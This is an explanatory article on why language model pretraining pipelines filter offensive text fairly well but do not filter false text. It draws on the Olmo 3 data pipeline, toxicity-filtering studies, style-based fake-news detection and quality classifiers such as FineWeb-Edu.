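# Separating factual from non-factual text in language model training data

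## How web training data is made, and where the problem of false text comes in

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It gets most of its knowledge of the world from a pretraining corpus, which contains trillions of words of text, mostly from the web. A good deal of that text is false. Some of it is outdated, and some is fiction or humour that was never meant as fact. Developers filter the corpus before training and remove pornography, spam and abusive language with some success. They have no comparably effective filter for falsehood, and their models sometimes state false things with complete confidence. Research on separating factual from non-factual text tries to identify which text is true, or at least which text comes from people who are usually right, so that the model can learn mainly from that text.

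### From crawl to corpus

Most developers, including many who release their finished models, do not publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) publishes the data and code behind a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and reports how much each cleaning step removed.

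The raw material comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that periodically copies large parts of the public web and lets anyone download the copies. The Olmo team took 104 of these snapshots, from mid-2013 to the end of 2024, which contained 252.6 billion documents. A program extracts the text from each page and drops the layout code. The text then goes through filters, nearly all of which are simple rules.

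| Filter | What it removes | Share of all documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Pages whose address contains a banned word | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short and very long pages | 40.4% |
| Symbols | Pages with too many symbols or too few letters | 22.1% |
| Repetition | Pages that repeat themselves | 12.5% |
| Lines | Pages left empty once stock phrases such as "read more" are gone | 2.8% |
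| Language | Pages not in English | 2.4% |
| Sentences | Pages with many odd sentences, for example strings of capitalised words | 3.7% |

The first four rows make up the 76% that Ettinger and colleagues report for their heuristic filters, and the whole table comes to about 85%. Length accounts for most of this. The list of banned words, meant to catch adult sites and spam, accounts for less than 1%. The language filter is a small classifier that estimates the probability that a page is in English and drops anything below 0.65. All this cost about $11,300 in rented computing time, or roughly four and a half cents per million documents. Anyone who wants to check facts at this stage has to keep to a similar budget or justify spending much more.

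Of the 38.7 billion remaining documents, 67% were exact duplicates. Near-duplicates made up 23% of the rest, and the team kept only the version with the latest crawl date from each cluster. They then removed long passages that recurred across pages, which left 9.7 billion documents. As a side effect, deduplication reduces a rumour that ten thousand sites have copied word for word to a single page, but it leaves in the corpus all the pages where people have put the same misconception in their own words.

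Next, a classifier gives each page a "quality" score based on how closely it resembles a chosen reference set. Within each of 24 topics, the team discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeats the best ones up to seven times. It then mixes the web text with other sources. To set the proportions, the team trains many tiny models on different mixtures, tests them on mathematics, programming and question answering, and calculates which mixture should do best. The final mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Web pages supply 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6% and program code 6.9%. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, which many readers would consider the factual core, supply 0.04%.

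No step in this sequence checks whether a statement is true. A fluent page arguing that the Earth is flat would pass every rule in the table. The question-answering tasks give accuracy some indirect influence on the mixture, but only over how much text to take from whole topics and sources. Statements go unchecked partly because trillions of tokens are far too many for people to filter or edit by hand, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Factuality of Large Language Models*.

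### What next-token prediction rewards

Training on the finished corpus needs no labels from people. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, describe how the text supplies its own: cut a sentence before its last word, use the first part as the input and the missing word as the correct answer. In practice the cut falls before every token in turn, and training adjusts the network so as to make this sum, the loss, as small as possible:

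L = −∑ₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token the author wrote at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to that token, given all the tokens before it. The formula contains only text and probabilities.

Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences about how much of the brain people use, of which 60 give the popular myth (10%) and 40 give the truth (all of it). If a model gives the myth a probability of p, its average loss at the word that states the amount is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.67. A model that gave the myth a probability of only 0.1 would have a loss of 1.42, and further training would push it back towards the myth. The probability depends on context, so a model can learn that the myth is common on self-help pages and rare in neurology lectures. But its loss will still be higher if it gives the myth a low probability in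 contexts where people usually repeat it.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using demonstrations of good answers, comparisons between better and worse ones, and rewards, some of which are for answers that a program can check. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo base model took about 47 days to produce, and post-training took about 9 more. The 47 days include midtraining, a stage that uses 100 billion tokens of selected material. The developers label more than half of that material synthetic, which mostly means that other models wrote or rewrote it. Post-training can greatly change how a model answers, including whether it ever answers "I don't know". The corpus still matters because, according to Wang and colleagues, a model's facts come mostly from pretraining.

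### Kinds of untrue text, and kinds of false answer

The brain myth is an ordinary error, because the people who write it believe it. Disinformation is false text written to mislead. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) cites a case of fraud that fits this description, in which the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew 120 computer-generated papers full of fake references in 2014. Such papers look like text that a developer would want more of. Fiction and jokes are different again. A novelist who writes that dragons live behind a mountain range is not asserting it, and neither is someone who jokes that a man's legs are as short as his memory.

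Outdated statements are harder to classify. "Obama is president" was true in 2012, so a news report from that year that contains it is factual text. The statement becomes false only when a model repeats it years later without the date. Because of these differences, errors and disinformation are candidates for removal or correction, but a novel needs only some sign that it is a novel, and an old news report needs its date.

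Models' false answers also differ in whether they are copied from the training text. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) quotes GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, saying that a smashed mirror brings seven years of bad luck. This is an imitative falsehood, which a model gives because it is common in the training text. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that the model has not copied from anywhere, such as a wrong sum or an invented reference. Evans and colleagues attribute GPT-3's arithmetic mistakes to poor modelling of the text and expected larger models to make fewer of them. They thought the mirror answer came from good modelling, so they saw no reason to expect larger models to stop giving it. GPT-3 is an old model and its particular mistakes are no guide to current assistants, but the argument concerns the training objective, which has not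 changed.

Some answers fall in between. When asked for the closest supermarket, GPT-3's answer was the corner of Main Street and Elm Street. That may be right for someone in the United States, but it was wrong for the questioners, who were in Oxford.

Researchers use these words in different ways. Wang and colleagues trace "hallucination" back to work on tasks like summarising, where it meant content that the source document does not support, even if the content happened to be true. Many later authors apply it to any false output. The narrower sense is the useful one for training data, because deleting false text can only remove falsehoods that came from that text. Either kind of falsehood becomes a confident one when the model states it without any sign of doubt.

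### The problem as researchers stated it in 2021

Three long papers from 2021 describe the problem in terms that still hold up fairly well. In one of them, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind treated it as a design fault. They called data "misspecified" when learning from it does not lead to what people want, and they included web corpora because of their biases and factual inaccuracies. OpenAI had filtered Common Crawl for GPT-3 with a classifier that judged how similar each page was to a curated collection, and Kenton and colleagues expected the filtered data to still be somewhat misspecified. Their evidence concerned social bias in the curated collection, not factual errors, so their claim about accuracy was a reasonable expectation that they had not tested.

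They also warned that models would soon be trained by accident on the output of earlier models and grow more confident in it. Developers now train on model output deliberately, as the Olmo midtraining data shows, but they select the material, and much of it is mathematics and code, where mistakes are easier to catch.

Weidinger and colleagues, also largely from DeepMind, explain why we should expect a model to say false things. They argue mainly that the likelihood of a sentence does not reliably indicate its truth, since "pigs fly" may appear often in a corpus without being correct. They add that a true sentence and its denial can be almost identical in wording, as with "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly", and they cite a 2020 experiment by Kassner and Schütze in which the early models ELMo and BERT did not reliably distinguish such pairs. Finally, they argue that the truth of a sentence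 like "Obama is president" depends on when and where someone says it, which training text does not record.

These arguments are not equally strong. The experiment tested models far smaller than today's. The point about context is overstated, since web pages often carry a date, an author and an address, though whether these reach the model depends on the cleaning steps. The Olmo pipeline, for example, strips web addresses out of its academic PDFs. The argument from likelihood does not depend on the other two. It follows directly from the loss function, and the paper also concludes that a model trained only on true sentences would still give some false answers.

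Evans and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, went on to ask what developers could do, and made three proposals for changing the data:

1. Reweight the sources. Developers would write new texts and filter existing ones, so that textbooks, academic papers, legal texts and discussions among scientists count for more and less reliable material counts for less.
2. Annotate truth. The corpus would include texts with evaluations of their truthfulness attached, either from social media users who flag false posts or from people who do the work specially for training.
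3. Add grounding information, such as maps, pictures, sensor readings and databases, that helps to settle whether a statement is true.

They suggested trying these ideas but ran no experiments. They also warned that web text may become hard to filter for accuracy once AI systems write most of it.

They also acknowledged that curating the data might be unnecessary, and called their argument that imitation leads to falsehood speculative. GPT-3, with no special treatment of its data, scored 44% across a wide range of standardised tests, well above chance. Its confidence rose and fell with its accuracy (a correlation of 0.81), though a model that is consistently overconfident could show the same pattern. They thought larger models would develop a better implicit understanding of evidence and proof. If developers could draw on that understanding through careful prompts or a little extra training,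 they might get truthful answers without changing the corpus, which is more expensive. This is the main alternative to data curation, and the argument from likelihood doesn't rule it out.

The claim to test is that filters work tolerably well on offensive text but less well on false text, because offence is mostly in the words, while the truth of a sentence depends on something outside it. On this view, quality filters don't solve the problem because they select for a manner of writing. Truth labels would have to apply to individual claims, and there are too many of those to check, so developers must either estimate which sources are reliable or hope that the model learns to distinguish true claims from false ones. If they managed this well, models would state fewer falsehoods with confidence, but how many fewer is an open question.

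## What a filter can read from the text: offensiveness compared with truth

Toxicity filters remove hateful, abusive and sexual text from a corpus. They need little enough compute to run over billions of pages, and they change how models trained on the filtered text write, so they are the obvious template for a truth filter. Most of them judge a page only by its wording. The same method could remove false text only to the extent that wording indicates whether a text is true.

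### How a toxicity filter works

The simplest filter is a list of banned words. Researchers at Google used one to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from the Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. The list was public and was first written to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The researchers removed every page that contained a listed word. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted 395 million documents in C4 without this step and 365 million with it. The filter removed less than 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word.

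Some filters use web addresses instead of the text of the page. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for each address based on the suspicious words in it, weighted by severity. Such a blocklist is already a judgement about sources, since it removes pages without anyone reading them.

A classifier takes more work to build:

1. Developers collect texts, usually comments from online forums, and pay people to label each one as toxic or not. Perspective API, a widely used service from Google's Jigsaw unit, defines toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.
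2. They train a model to predict the labels from the text. Its output is a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the text is toxic. A score of 0.9 therefore means a more certain verdict than 0.6, and not a worse insult.
3. They run the model over every document in the corpus.
4. They choose a threshold and delete everything that scores above it.

The threshold is a matter of judgement. Perspective's documentation suggests values from 0.3 to 0.9, as Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) note in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*.

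### What filtering achieved, and what it cost

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained four versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, one with no further filtering and three with the data filtered at different Perspective thresholds. They gave each model 100,000 opening fragments of web text and generated 25 short continuations of each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The last column gives the loss on Wikipedia articles (lower is better).

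| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxic continuation after a toxic opening | Toxic continuation after a harmless opening | Loss on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% | 2.87 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 2.93 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 2.97 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 3.14 |

The filter worked, although halving the first figure required deleting 78% of the documents. The evaluation is partly circular, because Perspective was used both to select the training data and to score the results. Human raters confirmed that the filtered models were less toxic, but most of the outputs from heavily detoxified models that Perspective still rated very likely toxic were false alarms. For the strictest filter, 30% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

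Filtering the output was more effective than filtering the data. When the team left the corpus unfiltered, generated up to four candidates for each continuation and used a second classifier to pick an acceptable one, the figures fell to 31% after toxic openings and 5% after harmless ones.

The strictest data filter also made the model worse at predicting text. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model guesses the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model with a third of its parameters. Some of the decline may come from having much less text to learn from, although Welbl and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting. Loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. It also rose more on text about women and ethnic minorities than on text about men and European Americans.

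Longpre and colleagues found a similar trade-off with models of 1.5 billion parameters. Filtering C4 at a Perspective threshold of 0.3, which left 61% of the corpus, reduced toxic output but lowered question-answering performance by an average of 2.7% and made the models worse at recognising toxic language. When the team instead removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, question answering improved by 1.7% and the model became the best at recognising toxicity. Having less data, which the team suggests as a possible cause of the losses, can't fully explain them, because one of the quality filters left only 46% of the corpus and still produced a small gain.

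The same threshold can flag very different shares of documents in different studies. Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of documents with a threshold of 0.5, whereas Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of C4 scored 0.5 or higher. Longpre and colleagues used a copy of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list, but the list removes less than 8% of documents, so it cannot account for the gap. A reader who knows only that a corpus was filtered at 0.5 therefore knows very little about what is missing from it.

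Filtering also removes more text by or about some people than others. Using a statistical model of dialect, Dodge and colleagues found that the word list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English from C4, against 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual in content. Others concerned medicine, science, law and politics. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran several filters over samples of a 2024 crawl and counted the mentions of named people that were removed. The same word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men.

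### Removing toxic text or keeping it

These drawbacks have led some researchers to question whether offensive text should be removed at all. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models from the Olmo family on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25% of the corpus. As expected, they made the base models more toxic. On a set of prompts about minority groups, the average toxicity score rose from 41 to 50 out of 100 when 4chan supplied 10% of the text.

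The team then tried to detoxify the models by steering them. For each of the network's internal components, they fitted a simple classifier to separate toxic from harmless text, which gave a direction in the network's activations. They then shifted the activations along that direction, away from toxicity, as the model wrote. With weak steering, the model trained on clean data scored 36 and the model trained on data with 10% 4chan text scored 16. The benefit began to shrink when the share of 4chan text rose above 10%.

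The proposed explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for some concepts overlap. If toxic text is rare in training, the direction for toxicity overlaps with those for unrelated concepts, and suppressing it also interferes with them. With more toxic examples, the network learns a direction for toxicity that overlaps less with the others.

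This result is interesting but narrow. The models had one billion parameters and were trained on at most 26 billion tokens, less than half a percent of what the current Olmo models use. The added 4chan text helped ordinary fine-tuning on good answers very little (39 against 38), although it helped training on preferences between answers a good deal (39 against 27). The strongest steering reduced toxicity to 3 but seriously harmed the model's general ability to predict text. Li and colleagues tested only toxicity. A model might also need some false text to represent falsehood clearly, but their experiment gives no direct evidence of that.

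Other methods try to keep the information and remove the offence. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite toxic passages while keeping their meaning close to the original. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rephrases harmful documents, with an added explanation of the harm, to preserve the historical and scientific facts in them.

### What developers report filtering for

Stranisci and Hardmeier also reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the ways in which developers keep harmful text out of their corpora. They found eight:

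- using only authoritative sources, such as Wikipedia and books
- collecting pages by some sign of approval, such as links that Reddit users had upvoted
- quality filters
- toxicity classifiers
- word lists and other rules
- blocklists of web addresses
- human reviewers
- an internal safety policy, which the report mentions but does not spell out.

For another ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the developers reported no such filtering.

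None of the eight checks whether a statement is true. This is limited evidence that developers don't check facts, because Stranisci and Hardmeier were studying harm. They searched the reports for words such as "toxic", "hate" and "stereotype", so they could easily have missed a passage about factual accuracy. They also found that recent reports describe filtering in very general terms, so a developer could be checking facts without mentioning it.

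The newest reports do not suggest that anything has changed. Under safety filtering, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and not-safe-for-work content, and mentions plans to add detectors for individual harms, but it lists no filter for accuracy.

### The argument from wording

The usual explanation for this gap has four premises and a conclusion:

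1. A filter of this kind computes its score from the wording of a text.
2. The wording mostly settles whether a text is offensive, so a rater needs no other information to label it.
3. Whether a text is true depends on the world as well as on the wording.
4. Two texts can therefore differ by a single word and have opposite truth values, as "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" do.
5. So the filter cannot separate true text from false text.

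A classifier can give the two sentences different scores even though they differ by only one word, so the conclusion does not follow from their similarity. Offensive language has pairs like this too, such as the insult "she is an idiot" and the inoffensive "she is no idiot."

What makes truth harder becomes clear if we add two more sentences, "pigs can fly" and "pigs cannot fly". Suppose a filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights, and keeps the sentences with the higher totals. To rank the bird sentences correctly, it needs

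w(can) > w(cannot).

To rank the pig sentences correctly, it needs

w(cannot) > w(can).

No set of weights satisfies both, so simple classifiers that add up evidence word by word fail on these four sentences no matter how much data they learn from. Any list of banned words fails too. The same kind of filter works tolerably well on insults because a slur makes a sentence more likely to be offensive in almost any context, but no word consistently makes a sentence more likely to be false.

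A neural network does more than add up weights, so it can learn to score all four sentences correctly, but it has to store the fact that birds fly and pigs do not. That fact doesn't help it score a sentence about the boiling point of ethanol. Toxicity classifiers generalise much better. *Safety Pretraining* trained one of its harm classifiers on 10,000 examples that experts had labelled, and such a classifier is useful on pages outside its training data because the same insults and themes recur all over the web. Ten thousand labelled claims would teach a classifier about those claims, closely related ones, and whatever style true claims happen to share. The argument is sound if it means that learning to recognise falsehood from wording requires learning either the facts themselves or a style that goes with them.

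Even a classifier with access to every fact cannot label "Obama is president" true or false without a date. Offensiveness can also depend on information missing from the text. Dodge and colleagues point out that a reclaimed slur is less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, and a corpus seldom records who is speaking.

### Detecting false news by its style

A filter could detect false statements without knowing the facts if falsehood had a recognisable style. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, using examples very similar to the bird sentences. They took New York Times articles, deleted "not" or "no" in some places, and inserted the same number of negations in other places where the word was plausible according to a language model. Each altered article contained several false statements,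 but its style was unchanged.

In a second test, the language model Grover generated answers to questions about CNN articles, and annotators marked each answer as true or false. The team used a classifier built on Grover as the detector in every test, retraining it on examples from each task.

| Task for the detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original article or one with 2 changed negations | 53% |
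| Original article or one with 10 changed negations | 65% |
| True or false answer, both written by Grover | 71% |
| Answer written by a person or by Grover | 83% |
| Article written by a person, or one that ends in a single machine-written sentence | 95% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The detector could hardly identify articles in which someone had reversed two statements. The last row rules out the explanation that the detector was simply weak, because it could find one machine-written sentence at the end of a long article.

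The 71% accuracy on true and false answers is better than chance, but some of it comes from differences in length. An answer with any false part counted as false, so false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length reached 56%. On answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%. The negation test has a flaw that lowers scores instead. When people tried the same task, they mistook many altered articles for originals, and in about 40% of their mistakes the added negation had not changed the meaning. Some of the "false" articles were therefore not false, and even a perfect fact-checker would have scored below 100%.

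Schuster and colleagues deliberately made style uninformative by using true and false text written by the same author or the same model. Earlier studies had found differences in wording between deceptive and honest writing, and Schuster and colleagues attribute those studies' success mainly to the way people's language changes when they lie. Even so, style has been a poor guide to accuracy in human-written news. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Potthast and colleagues in which style separated extremely partisan news from mainstream news with an F1 score of 0.78, but separated fake news from real news with a score of only 0.46. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of targets found, and 1 is perfect.)

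Language models have since made it easy to change style without changing content. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (2023) reports that the best text-based detectors performed much worse on articles that a model had restyled. The entertainment-news paper reports that rewriting fake news in the style of reputable outlets reduced F1 scores by up to 38%. It also describes a 2023 study in which detectors labelled genuine news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it. For a pretraining corpus, mislabelling genuine text may be the more serious mistake, because developers now have models rewrite much of their own data, while few people who post false claims are trying to get past a training filter.

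All these experiments concern news, and mostly deliberate deception. None measures how well style reveals an honest mistake. Style may be less useful for that, because people who believe the brain myth have no reason to write about it differently from anything else they believe.

### Objections to the contrast

Toxicity labels are less reliable than this argument implies. When Welbl and colleagues had several people rate the same text, the raters' agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that an average of 6.16% of the labels were wrong in 11 datasets that developers can use to train harmless models. Models trained on the corrected labels were noticeably better. Classifiers also disagree with one another. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, one common classifier flagged only 36% of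 the sentences that another had flagged.

Truth labels may be more consistent than offensiveness labels if the raters can look things up. Two of Schuster and colleagues' annotators, who could check answers against the article and outside knowledge, agreed at 0.78 on a comparable scale. They labeled only 100 answers to fairly simple questions, after the team had removed the nonsensical ones, and agreement would surely be lower on disputed topics. Still, the result suggests that truth is hard to label more because raters lack evidence than because "true" is vague. In the same study, one volunteer judged answers from the text alone and scored 0.68, while another used outside sources and scored 0.84. With one person in each condition, this is only suggestive, but the text-only score is about the same as the detector's 0.71.

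Quotation and reporting are a problem for toxicity filters too. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) sorts web pages into safe, toxic and "topical", a class for pages that discuss a harmful subject without being harmful themselves. Most of its classifier's false alarms were pages that report on harm. The missing context is usually elsewhere on the page, so a classifier given more of the page may label it correctly. Welbl and colleagues likewise found that automatic scores agreed better with human ratings when the samples were longer. But when a page confidently repeats a myth, a longer extract helps a filter judge whether the claim is true only if it contains evidence or indicates how reliable the author is.

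An imperfect filter, like those used for toxicity, could still remove some false text if falsehood goes even loosely with certain styles, but it could also remove a lot of true text. Suppose 10% of the pages in a corpus are false, and a detector judges 71% of true pages and 71% of false pages correctly, as if the result for Grover's answers held for the whole web. Deleting every page it flags would reduce the false share from 10% to about 4%, but it would also delete a third of the corpus, and about four out of five deleted pages would be true. With the 53% accuracy from the test with two changed negations, the developer would delete nearly half the corpus to reduce the false share from 10% to 9%.

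A detector that works by style would also delete pages unevenly, removing true statements in unusual or unpolished prose and keeping false ones in good prose, including fake academic papers. If its effects resembled those of the word list used to filter C4, speakers of minority dialects would have the largest share of their text removed.

The strongest objection to the argument is that its first premise fails if the classifier is itself a large language model. The score then no longer depends on the wording alone, because the model has learned many facts about birds, pigs and ethanol. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* found the language models of 2023 inadequate as detectors of fake news, but models have improved greatly since. The 2026 paper on entertainment news describes their judgements of truth as increasingly capable but unstable. A filter of this kind is a fact-checker, with the expense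 that fact-checking involves. It also learned its facts from an earlier corpus, so it may pass misconceptions that were common there.

The difference between offensiveness and truth is therefore one of degree, though a very large one. Both show partly in the wording, and both sometimes depend on a speaker, date or situation that the text does not record. But a small classifier can learn most of what it needs about offensive language from some thousands of examples and apply it to the whole web, whereas recognising false statements requires knowledge about as varied as the statements themselves.

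## What quality filters select, and why it is not accuracy

Developers use toxicity filters to remove pages and quality filters to choose which of the remaining pages to keep. Wang and colleagues list the quality filter OpenAI built for GPT-3 among the remedies for misinformation in training data. This is reasonable, since Wikipedia probably contains fewer errors than the average web page, and pages that resemble it might contain fewer errors too. Whether they do depends on how the filter measures resemblance.

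### How a page gets its score

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to build a quality filter. A developer takes a small reference set of text that seems good and an equal number of random documents from the crawl. A program turns each document into a list of numbers that reflects its wording and subject, and a simple classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then gives every document in the crawl a score between 0 and 1, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring fraction. The random documents serve as bad examples only because they came from the crawl. Nobody judges them individually, and some are excellent.

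An ideal classifier of this kind would give a page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_crawl(x)),

where p_ref(x) is the probability of such a page in the reference set and p_crawl(x) is its probability in the crawl. If someone changes one sentence of a Wikipedia article from true to false, the wording and subject of the article barely change, so its score barely changes either.

Under this formula, a page can also score highly because it is unlike the crawl, even if it is not much like the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose. But for every reference set except ARC-Easy, the model's loss on the reference text fell and then rose as the selection became stricter. With two of the sets, strict filtering left the model worse at predicting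 the reference text than no filtering. So even filtering with a reference set in which every sentence was true would not guarantee a corpus that resembles it. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that "quality" in this sense is close to similarity of style or subject.

### The GPT-3 filter and unreliable news

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's filter from the company's 2020 description. Their good examples were 80 million words from each of three sources: Wikipedia, Books3 (a large collection of e-books), and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. Their bad examples were 240 million words from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. The classifier used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and sorted 91.7% of held-out text correctly.

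A third of the reference set came from Books3, whose most common authors write mainly romance, mystery and children's books. The filter therefore learned to keep fiction as well as encyclopaedia articles.

To test whether the score tracks accuracy, Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability on an existing list and 7,700 from outlets rated low. They compared the two score distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and found no significant difference (p = 0.085).

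The samples are large, so the p-value is not above 0.05 simply because there were too few articles. If the test used all the articles, p = 0.085 implies that the share passing the filter would have differed by at most about 2 percentage points between reliable and unreliable outlets, wherever a developer had set the cut-off.

The design's weakness is that the ratings apply to outlets, not to individual articles, and unreliable outlets also publish true stories. If 30% of the articles from unreliable outlets and 5% of those from reliable ones were false, and the filter gave true articles similar scores wherever they appeared, a gap of 2 points between outlets could reflect a gap of 8 points between true and false articles. With shares of 10% and 5%, it could reflect a gap of 40 points. The test therefore rules out a filter that strongly favours reliable outlets, but it rules out one that strongly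 favours true articles only if unreliable outlets publish a much larger share of false articles.

The test also didn't control for subject, which has a large effect on the score. Among 10,000 opinion pieces from high school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, after adjusting for length and pronouns. If unreliable outlets write more about national politics, the higher scores for that subject could offset lower scores for poor reporting.

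Some of the scores show how little the filter depended on accuracy:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| Student newspaper interview about a pupil's plans after graduation | 0.001 |
| English exam essays on whether guided group travel is best (average) | 0.05 |
| English exam essays on whether advertisements exaggerate (average) | 0.74 |
| Article claiming that Germany is starving unvaccinated people | 0.93 |
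| Article using birth statistics to cast doubt on the pandemic | 0.98 |

Gururangan and colleagues chose the individual articles as illustrations, so they don't show how common such cases are. The article in the last row opens with official birth figures and follows them with the suggestion that a global elite wants to reduce the population, so even a fact-checker would have to separate its claims before labelling it. The essay averages come from 12,100 essays, in which topic predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grades did (the correlation between score and grade was 0.12).

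### Educational value and instruction-like text

Many newer filters replace the reference set with ratings from a language model. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the best-known example, FineWeb-Edu. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. A small classifier learned to reproduce the ratings and scored 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 GPU hours. Discarding pages below a fixed score left 1.3 trillion tokens. Models trained on these tokens did much better on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, multiple-choice tests of school and university subjects.

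DCLM, another widely used corpus, has a reference set of answers rather than encyclopaedic text. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the set combines model-written answers to instructions with top-voted answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. A high score means that a page reads like a helpful answer. Votes may favour correct explanations to some extent, but people who need a simple explanation usually can't check it.

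Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much educational scores depend on presentation. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep the information and change only the format. Average scores rose with all three classifiers they tried, from 1.19 to 1.49 for FineWeb-Edu. Depending on the classifier, 5% to just over 7% of pages went from a score of 2 or lower to one that passed the usual cut-off of 3.

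Some of this increase may be deserved, since a rewrite can remove clutter and make a page easier to learn from. The rewriting model may also have changed some facts by mistake. But a classifier that measured accuracy would be unlikely to score the same information higher in a different format. Part of the problem is the ratings the classifier learned from. On 100 pages whose scores had changed a lot after rewriting, students following the same rating instructions scored the pages an average of 0.77 points lower than a Llama model did.

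Developers judge these classifiers mainly by benchmark scores. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality as predicted usefulness for pretraining and calls it a proxy for benchmark performance, "not intrinsic document quality". The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes training test models on the text each candidate classifier selects and comparing the results. Benchmarks reward correct answers, so this procedure indirectly selects for accuracy, at least on the subjects the benchmarks cover.

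Benchmark scores can also rise for other reasons. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, cite earlier work that attributes much of FineWeb-Edu's success to its focus on the subjects that benchmarks test. They also found that quality classifiers tend to give very high ratings to benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web, so a strict filter may improve results partly by keeping the test questions.

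The Olmo 3 pipeline also uses its quality score to decide how often to repeat a page, and the Beam developers do the same with twenty quality tiers. Repetition makes the accuracy of high-scoring pages more important. The example corpus has 60 sentences that give the brain myth and 40 that give the truth. If ten of the myth sentences are on pages that the developer includes seven times, and everything else appears once, the myth's share rises from 60% to 75%. If ten of the true sentences are on those pages instead, it falls to 37.5%.

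### Ratings that include accuracy

A single score hides a lot of information, so several teams now have models rate pages on separate dimensions. Most of these dimensions concern presentation, subject or difficulty. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) lists the four that a system called Meta-rater uses: professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. *CuraWeb* (2026) includes a dimension for spelling, grammar and punctuation.

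*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) covers the most properties, 18. None of them is factual accuracy, and "content quality" means the quality of writing and presentation. The closest to accuracy are commercial bias and how quickly a page's information loses its value. The second could help with outdated text. Idahl and colleagues note that a page can have a high educational score and still be out of date or heavily commercial.

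Godey and colleagues had a Llama model label 500,000 French and English documents as low, medium or high quality based on six criteria: factual reliability and the use of credible sources, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth, and usefulness. Because the model gave each document one label for all six, it could still rate a clear, detailed page with false claims as high quality. They then trained a small classifier to predict the labels from the first 512 tokens of each document. The classifier confused low with high in only about 1% of test cases, but this measures its agreement with Llama, not whether Llama recognised false claims.

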